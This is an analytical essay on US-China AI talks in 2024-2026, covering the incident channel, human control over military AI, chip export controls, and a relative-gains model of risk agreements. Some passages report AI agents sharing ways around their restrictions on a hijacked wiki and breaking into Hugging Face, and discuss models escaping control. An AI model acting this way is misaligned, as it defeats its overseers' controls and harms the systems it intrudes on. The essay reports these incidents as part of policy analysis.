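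American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and approached the talks as a matter of national security. Chinese officials seemed to see them more as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, the most important of which limit sales of advanced chips. The two sides issued no joint statement.

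Six months later, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in one sentence that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington gave up little, since the United States had adopted the same rule for itself in 2022, and neither side offered the other a way to check compliance. But the sentence covered a specific decision, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting, so nobody had to rely on one government's claim that the other had agreed.

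### Beijing in May, New York in June

On 14 May 2026, during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the US and Chinese delegations were discussing "guardrails" for AI. He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) linked the talks to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. Banks were hurrying to repair their systems.

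Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead in AI, and said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. He did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead. He expected to build "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then spread them to the rest of the world.

The Chinese government confirmed much less. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. His reason was that the two leading AI powers should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, for the benefit of everyone. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* described Guo as confirming Bessent's earlier remarks, but the account by China's state news agency, Xinhua's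 *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), does not mention a protocol or criminals.

Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, suggested in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing also wanted to forestall new American tariffs and export controls. That is an outsider's inference, though it fits what Chinese officials had said after Geneva. Around the time of the summit, the United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, the second most powerful AI chip made by the American company Nvidia.

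Bessent was blunter at the Economic Club of New York on 23 June. "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," he said, ranking it above safety and job losses. He repeated that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

In this remark, Bessent stated American policy and guessed at Chinese motives. He described himself as one of the government's main people on AI, so his word is good evidence of the policy. It is much weaker evidence of the motives, and Guo had given a different reason for wanting talks. If Bessent is right, Beijing might lose interest once it catches up. He used this as an argument for staying ahead, though it could also have been an argument for reaching an agreement soon.

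### The alert system

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for shared international rules on governing AI and shared technical standards. Trump resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

By September the American government was describing its aim in the talks more modestly. Bessent told Curi and Caputo that Washington was ready to discuss risks both countries faced (*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). On 20 September he met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism", through which each government would tell the other about AI incidents that could affect national security.

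He explained to reporters that the two leading AI powers should become more transparent to each other. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report on the meeting, adds that Xinhua mentioned only a discussion of issues "relating to AI". According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not say whether it accepted the alert system.

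Bessent and He were also negotiating tariffs, whereas American security officials and diplomats had led the 2024 talks in Geneva. Ministers who handle both AI and tariffs can more easily trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. But Bessent and He left out chips, the trade issue most closely connected with AI.

### Washington: one dialogue with two names

Two days later Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage AI rather than rein it in, and would reject any global mechanism to control it. He had called fears about AI a hoax earlier that month. On 24 September, hours before his meeting with Xi, he wrote online that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said China wanted the same, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He seems to have meant that existing law was enough, since the Department of Justice (DOJ)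 prosecutes people after they break the law.

The Chinese account of the meeting gives a different impression. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports Xi as saying that the two countries might compete in AI but had more reason to cooperate, and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He wanted them to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and keep it under human control. Xi did not mention export controls in this passage, but he probably had them in mind, since refusing to sell a rival the best chips is an obvious way to guard against it.

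According to the ministry, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen their cooperation on it. This is hard to reconcile with what he had posted that morning. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, noted that the White House had not published its own account of the meeting by the next morning. The Chinese account may be accurate, since leaders are often politer in private than online, but it gives Trump's reply in Beijing's wording.

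Both governments then published lists of what they had agreed on. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. The Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

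| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

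The two passages are so alike that officials must have negotiated the wording. They are the clearest agreed text on AI that the two governments produced in 2026. They commit each side only to exchanging views and setting up a channel.

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump says he prefers this term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list still used "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass people at nearly everything, but Trump uses it for AI in general, so the two names probably refer to the same dialogue about the same systems. Even so, a government that did not want to report an embarrassing accident could use the difference to argue that the model involved was not a superintelligence.

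Neither text defines an incident. Stan (2026) noted this about the American text in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what the two governments would tell each other. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese electricity supplier's network, Bessent's New York proposal would presumably call for a warning, provided American officials thought the intrusion affected national security. It is less clear whether they would have to report a model that escaped its controls inside an American laboratory and did no harm in China, or whether Beijing could use the channel to ask about criminals who were attacking China with an American model.

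The Chinese list also includes a promise that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but it does not connect the memorandum with AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), another Associated Press report, described the one-page Chinese statement as light on detail.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that Washington was committed to dialogue but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The American position was therefore to exchange information with China but refuse the sort of international rules that Xi had asked for in July.

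### A speech and a chip rule

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that "our interests will not always coincide".

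These were mostly American expectations. The September texts commit the two governments to exchange views on risks and benefits but do not mention model testing. Exchanging best practices would also be a fairly limited step, because a government can explain how it tests whether a model can plan a cyberattack without revealing how well its own models did.

Bessent's description of the incident channel had changed a little since September, when he spoke of incidents that could affect national security. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text released by the Treasury, each nation would now be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents "involving its models". On that description, each government would report failures by its own country's systems. The laboratory escape might then count, if officials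 considered it serious, but a government would have to tell its rival about something the rival might never have discovered. The accounts of the speech in Newsroom America and The Straits Times do not mention the protocol against criminals and terrorists that Bessent had announced in May.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Renting had allowed these companies to train models on chips without importing them, and so to avoid controls that covered only exports to China. Bessent said afterwards that the government had "curtailed" this remote access. China could still buy the H200 under licence, but nothing more advanced. He added that China was ordering few of them because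 it was trying to build its own chips, and that he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

The United States was tightening its controls on Chinese AI in the same week that it was preparing to talk about shared risks. The timing may owe something to domestic politics, and Washington may not have meant the announcement as a message to Xi. American newspapers had reported allegations that a suspected Chinese agent was close to Nvidia's chief executive, which China's Foreign Ministry called groundless. Bessent had also spoken of differences between his department and Commerce over chip restrictions, though he later played them down.

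### Shenzhen: three accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. The main public accounts of what they agreed about AI, a Chinese government summary and separate interviews with Trump and Bessent, do not match.

The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is general. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's view, not as something the two sides had agreed. The summary doesn't mention guardrails, military decisions or the new chip restrictions, although it includes a general call by Xi for the two sides to address each other's concerns on trade.

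Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The phrase appeared in headlines such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but it does not refer to any published list of measures.

He also told the APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented this as a contrast with Xi, which is fair for international rules. But Trump's two statements are consistent, because a president can refuse to let an international body regulate American companies and still accept a few limits that he and Xi have chosen. Trump also acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful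 management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Bessent reported the most specific commitment on 20 November, again on CNBC. He said the two presidents had agreed that people must always be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described the agreement as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and said competition between the two countries did not affect this point. He also argued that American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The quotations are from *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters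 report published by AsiaOne.

Bessent's versions differ in how much they would forbid. If a general ordered an air campaign and an AI system then picked each target and fired without asking anyone, the last version would allow it because a human was involved in launching the operation, but the first would forbid it because choosing a target is a military decision. A system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react might also violate the first version but not the last. An officer who approves a hundred recommended targets in a few minutes without examining any of them is also "involved" in some sense.

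Beijing's published account does not confirm any of these versions of the agreement. Xi's call for human control over AI is broad enough to include weapons, but he did not mention them. EconoTimes also found no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders in the Foreign Ministry's account. It noted that the ministry recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence". In September the ministry reported him as talking about AI, so Beijing seems to have accepted his term, at least when reporting his remarks.

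Bessent may well be telling the truth. He had just returned from the meeting, presidents sometimes agree to things that neither side publishes, and China endorsed a narrower sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024. But both governments put the Lima commitment in writing. Beijing has not published its own version of the Shenzhen talks, so the only evidence that both presidents accept the military point is Bessent's summary of a conversation held through interpreters. Khrushchev and Kennedy's negotiators came away from a conversation in 1962 with different numbers of inspections in mind, and the word "involved" leaves more room for misunderstanding than a number like "three".

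### The November session and the Miami summit

Under the September texts, another exchange in the dialogue was due by, or in, November. As of 17 November it had not taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session between officials. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation. Yonhap had read the American text that way in September, and Bessent said before the trip that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If they counted it, the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would have had to fit into an hour that also covered tariffs, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan.

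Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade seems likely to come first. The two countries still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, suggested that the two governments might prefer to begin with something relatively easy, and said that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

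Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", but Xinhua did not report whether the plan would cover AI. The incident channel remains unfinished. The two governments have not said publicly who would answer a message, how serious an incident would have to be to warrant one, or what either side would do after receiving an alert.

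## Which American and Chinese interests in AI are shared, tradable or opposed

The United States and China agreed to exchange views on AI's risks without saying which risks they meant. An AI system might break into a power grid by accident, a terrorist might use one to design a virus, or one country might pull ahead of the other in military AI. The two governments want the same outcome in the first two cases but not in the third. The table sorts seven subjects that they have discussed or that others have urged them to discuss. Neither government publishes its priorities, so the sorting is a judgment based on what officials have said and refused, and on what each side would gain or lose.

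| Subject | American position | Chinese position | Effect of agreement on relative power | Verdict on interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Each side should alert the other to serious incidents | Has agreed to a channel | Small | Shared |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Common practices to keep them from exploiting powerful models | Prevent "misuse and abuse" | Small, unless it restricts open models, which would hurt China more | Shared, but opposed on open models |
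| Loss of control | Willing to discuss shared risks | AI must stay under human control | Depends on the remedy | Shared, but how much each side cares is unknown |
| Human decision in military action | Humans must be involved in major operations | Confirmed only for nuclear weapons | None for nuclear weapons; otherwise hurts the side with the faster AI | Shared for nuclear weapons, unknown for the rest |
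| Exchange of testing methods | Exchange best practices | Has agreed only to exchange views | Usually helps the side that is behind | Tradable for general methods, opposed for the most sensitive tests |
| Chip export controls | Keep and tighten them | Loosen them | Looser controls help China | Opposed, with some room for trades |
| Limits on pace or scale | Refuses | Refuses | Depends on what the limit counts | Opposed |

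### Incident warnings

If an American AI system broke into a Chinese power company's network by accident, both governments would want Beijing to know that nobody in Washington had ordered it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who take part in unofficial talks between the two countries, have proposed safeguards for such cases. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

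Sending a warning causes a government some embarrassment but little loss of power. On the public record, most of the embarrassment so far would have been American. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, describes how agents built by the American company OpenAI took over an abandoned German wiki and posted on it about 18,000 times, partly to share ways around their restrictions. Nearly 700 of the company's agents later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No Chinese model or laboratory was involved in either case. Chinese companies may have had accidents they kept quiet about, but Washington would probably have had more to report than Beijing.

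The two governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argued that they lack shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one. One side could therefore still misread a technical failure as an attack. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that rivals work on a common definition of an incident and specify who should receive which information. The easiest definition to agree on might be an event that the other government could mistake for an attack. That would leave out some events a government would rather not reveal, such as a model escaping its controls inside a laboratory and harming nobody abroad.

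Governments also may not know about an incident in time. A common model for the channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987, which exchange arms control messages around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*, points out that those centres report what governments themselves have done. But private companies develop the most advanced AI, and some of this year's break-ins came to light only because companies reported them. Unless the US government requires companies to report incidents, it can pass on only what they choose to tell it.

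Beijing might not answer, either. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Her objection applies more to a telephone call than to a written notice, which an officer can read without improvising a reply. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends regular contact before an emergency, which might also help.

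A warning has to be believable as well as prompt, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident. The warning would be more convincing if it included the network addresses the runaway system was using, since a deliberate attacker would be much less willing to reveal addresses that the victim could then block.

### Criminals and terrorists

The American and Chinese governments both want to keep terrorists from making biological weapons with AI and gangs from using it to rob their banks. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts for seven years, discusses shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September that governments could start with a ban on using AI to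 make biological weapons. Neither country would give up much by accepting such a ban, because neither relies on terrorists for its security.

The two countries may still check models for different things. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents collected in April 2024. They found fairly strong agreement about chemical and biological dangers, although American documents mentioned them more often. A state-linked Chinese institute tested for hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. American officials were more concerned with how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a list of chemicals and still help a chemist who asked more cleverly.

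The sharper conflict is over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make the model work) anyone can download. A developer can't take such a model back, and a user can remove its safeguards. Bessent told Curi and Caputo that he expected the talks to cover both open and closed models. China is promoting open models abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed ones, so a ban on releasing powerful models openly would hurt China more than the United States.

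Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face staff tried to use closed American models against the intruding agents, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Beijing could cite this case to argue that Washington's preferred remedy for misuse does more to protect American companies than to protect networks.

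The United States and China share an interest in keeping powerful hacking tools from criminals, but that interest probably doesn't extend to restricting their own hackers. A protocol would be easier to sign if it committed both governments to keeping these tools from criminals without requiring either to give up its own.

### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their wishes and they cannot stop it. If such a system caused a disaster on the scale that some researchers fear, the disaster would also harm the country that built it. The American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which lists "unintended issues of control" among the dangers of advanced AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a statement from talks between Chinese and Western scientists, who warned that misuse and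 loss of control could threaten humanity's existence.

It is much less clear how seriously either government takes the danger. Xi says that AI must remain under human control, but in September his Foreign Ministry criticised American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Trump has called fears about AI a hoax. In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues compared, some Chinese authors worried about AI that copies itself or evades oversight, but Americans discussed these risks far more. That comparison is now weak evidence of Washington's views, because its most important American document was an order by President Biden that the government has since cancelled.

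The leading country would not necessarily give up much in an agreement on AI control. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off without orders, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A method for stopping an AI system from copying itself might also be suitable to share.

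Sharing other safety methods would help a rival compete. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it better behaved but also more useful. If an American laboratory taught a Chinese one to do this better, it might reduce both the risk of an accident and the American lead.

### How much danger would justify an agreement

A state that values its survival can still refuse an agreement that makes survival more likely. Suppose state A is ahead in AI and its rival, B, is behind. A catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000 points. A proposed agreement would make one less likely, but it would cost A 4 points of its position and give B 8. The formula for what an outcome is worth to A is:

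U = own gain − r × other's gain

With a relative-gains weight (r) of 0.5, A counts half of B's gain as its own loss and half of B's loss as its own gain. The change in position is therefore worth −4 − (0.5 × 8), or −8, to A, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 + (0.5 × 1,000), or −500. Each percentage point by which the agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe is worth 5 to A, so A needs a reduction of more than 1.6 percentage points to come out ahead. A reduction of 2 percentage points would leave A ahead by 2, while a reduction of 1 would leave it behind by 3.

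Two officials who both want their country to survive can therefore disagree about whether to sign. An official who puts the total danger at 10 per cent should sign if the agreement would remove a fifth of it, while one who puts it at 1 per cent should refuse even if the agreement would remove all of it. Real opinions vary at least this much. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) cites a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who gave a 10 per cent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade, and reports that analysts disagree about how likely such a disaster is.

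The required reduction rises quickly with r:

| A's relative-gains weight (r) | What the change in position costs A | What avoiding a certain catastrophe is worth to A | Reduction in risk A needs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 750 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 500 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 250 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 11.2 | 100 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | No reduction is enough |

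At r = 1 a shared disaster has no weight, because it leaves neither country ahead of the other. It is hard to believe that any government thinks this way. If A cares about B's gains only because B could use them against A, B's ruin is no comfort when A is ruined too. A might then apply r to the change in position but not to the catastrophe, in which case it would need a reduction of 0.8 points at r = 0.5 and only 1.2 points at r = 1. Even a government obsessed with its lead could accept the agreement if it believed the danger was real.

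The reduction needed also depends on the invented losses. If the catastrophe lost 100,000 points instead of 1,000, a reduction of 0.016 percentage points would be enough at r = 0.5. People who expect extinction and people who expect a very bad cyberattack therefore make different calculations, even when they agree on the odds.

B can also compensate A for accepting. When the agreement cuts the risk by 1 point and leaves A at −3, B could give A slightly more than 2 units of something else, if A trusted B to deliver them. A would value both its own gain and B's loss, and the two together would bring A above zero. B would still be far better off than without the agreement.

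### Human decision in military action

The United States and China have both confirmed in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither would gain much from letting a machine start a nuclear war, so the rule hardly affects their relative power. Sisson would extend the rule so that only humans could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or its most important infrastructure. Jiang would also extend it, forbidding AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously and protecting energy, finance and healthcare as well. A country whose early-warning computers fail may think that a nuclear strike is coming, so both countries have reason to accept at least the limits on attacking command systems.

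Interests are harder to identify for other weapons. Bessent says the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, but Beijing has not confirmed this. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", citing AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. An official who believes that will not want to give up much military AI. Each government may want the other's forces to wait for human approval while its own move faster.

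Even if both governments were willing to require human approval for drone launches, neither could easily check that the other was complying. Under the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, a captain could see whether the other side's ship was keeping its distance, but a radar operator cannot see whether a person approved the launch of an incoming drone. Either side could also remove the approval step with a software update, perhaps on the first day of a war.

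Jiang wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use the same term for different amounts of autonomy. A shared definition would help prevent an officer from approving a hundred targets without examining them. It would do less to prevent leaders from making bad decisions themselves. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that this could happen because AI can speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information.

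### Testing methods

Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Washington would benefit if Chinese companies found dangerous abilities in their models before publishing them for anyone to download. Beijing would gain American experience and a say in rules that Bessent has described as American. One agreement could serve these different interests. For example, American experts could explain a testing procedure, and Chinese companies could agree to carry it out before they release an open model.

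The trade becomes riskier as the tests become more revealing. To find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack, a tester has to elicit the model's best performance. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the methods for doing this can also improve the model. Testers found that telling a model to think step by step made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A government that wants a dangerous ability can also use a good test of that ability to measure its own progress. The questions in a test of hacking skill may also reveal what the testers know about hacking.

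Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical work on four risks of cooperation: advancing AI in general, helping the rival catch up, exposing secrets and giving the rival a chance to do harm. They judged cooperation easier on shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents, and on research into ways to verify claims about AI. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. They judged cooperation harder on joint evaluations and shared infrastructure but did not rule it out. A joint test for false or biased answers, for example, would reveal little to the rival.

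The two countries' strongest agreement is not on the topics that worry people most. Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap on making AI reliable and on telling users how it works. They found only moderate overlap on testing, because both sides wanted standard tests but tested for different things. Talks on reliability could still be a useful start, since experts who have agreed on how to measure one property may find it easier to discuss another. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly said cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder it.

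Even a limited exchange needs people who understand the subject. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that American officials had hoped to set up a working group whose members had both technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. After many delays, the two governments instead included AI in Bessent's trade talks with He Lifeng before the September summit.

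### Chip export controls

Advanced chips let China train better models, which is why Beijing wants them and Washington restricts them. Their interests here are almost entirely opposed. According to Roytburg, looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. China says AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, while Bessent has said the United States must stay ahead.

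The controls appear to be holding China back. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia. They expect Huawei's products to improve a lot by 2030 but think the controls make it unlikely to catch up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could together leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

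Some trading is still possible because the controls can be loosened in part. The United States already sells China its second-best class of chip, and the ministers who discuss AI also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers buy from China. Washington might exchange a slightly better chip for a more reliable supply of these metals. This would be compensation, like the freeze on bases that Japan obtained in 1922. The two sides would still disagree about who should have the best chips.

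Exchanging chips for safety commitments would be more awkward. If Beijing expected chips in return for promising to test its models, it would have reason to hide any wish to test them anyway. American officials might then conclude that China does not care about safety, when it was only holding out for better terms. Keeping chips out of the AI talks, as negotiators did in September, avoids this problem but removes the concession that Beijing wants most.

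### Limits on the pace or scale of development

The American and Chinese governments both reject slowing down AI, but their reasons reflect opposed interests. The Americans want to keep their lead, and the Chinese most likely want to close the gap. The usual lesson of principled negotiation concerns the reverse case, in which opposed positions can hide compatible interests. The main calls for restraint have come from American companies. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had slowed its work.

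If both governments changed their minds and agreed to limit computing power, they would first have to agree on how much each has. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then estimated the chips inside from Huawei's sales. By their estimate, the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

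National totals show the gap between the countries, which comparisons of single sites do not. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 per cent. Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. In October ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented computing power at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, more than twelve times the Horinger total. The American restrictions of November may reduce it. Negotiators would have to decide whether computers that Chinese companies rent abroad count as Chinese.

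They would then have to choose what to limit. As an invented example, suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 20.

| Rule | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay where they are | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| Each may add 20 units | 120 | 40 | 3 to 1 |
| Each may have as many chips as the United States has now | 100 | About 30 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Each may have up to 50 units | 50 | 50 | None |

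The third row assumes that each country uses its own chips. By Cottier and Bye's figures, one of Nvidia's newer chips does as much work as about 3.3 of the Huawei chips at Horinger, so equal numbers of chips would still leave the United States well ahead. A limit on electricity would also favour the Americans, whose chips do more computing per megawatt. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, identify China's huge expansion of power generation as its strength, and a limit on electricity would cancel that strength. China would prefer the last row and the United States the first, and each could call its choice equal treatment.

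The naval powers of 1922 faced a similar choice and settled on a ratio, but battleships are easier to count than chips. Cottier and Bye examined the Horinger site closely, and their estimate still has a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Inspectors could narrow that range, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors checking chips might also learn about a data centre's security systems, and that a country helping to design the checking equipment might hide a flaw in it. They suggest developing the equipment openly and paying people who find flaws. Methods for checking what the chips are doing are still at an early stage.

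### What a lead is worth

How hard it is to agree on a limit also depends on what each government thinks it would lose by falling behind. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. If he is right, a small gain for China could decide the contest, and an American president should count nearly all of that gain as an American loss. In the catastrophe example, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the risk reduction the leader needs from 1.6 to 11.2 percentage points. The 4 points the leader gives up would also be worth more, because they might decide who wins.

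The same belief makes a freeze unacceptable to the side that is behind. If China accepted a freeze, it would be agreeing to lose, so it might prefer a dangerous race that it had some chance of winning.

The record so far gives only limited support to the idea of a decisive lead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap of between four and 14 months. The nine months that Ahmed mentions would fall within that range. American companies have made a great deal of money in that time, but their lead has not stopped China from following. This record is not conclusive, because a lead could become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research enough for the leader to pull away.

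The two countries may also be competing for different things. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), limits on Chinese industry and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. If, for example, China cares more than the United States about using AI widely in its factories, it might accept a limit on the largest training projects in return for freedom to use smaller models everywhere. That trade would fail if Beijing also believed that the largest models would decide the military balance.

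### Whether talks help the side that is behind

Sceptics suspect that the weaker side wants talks to slow the stronger one or learn from it. Bessent comes close to this view when he says China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead. Bucknall and colleagues explain the worry by noting that the leader usually has more to teach. Amodei, who favours pacing AI development, also sees a danger that Chinese companies could eventually overtake American ones.

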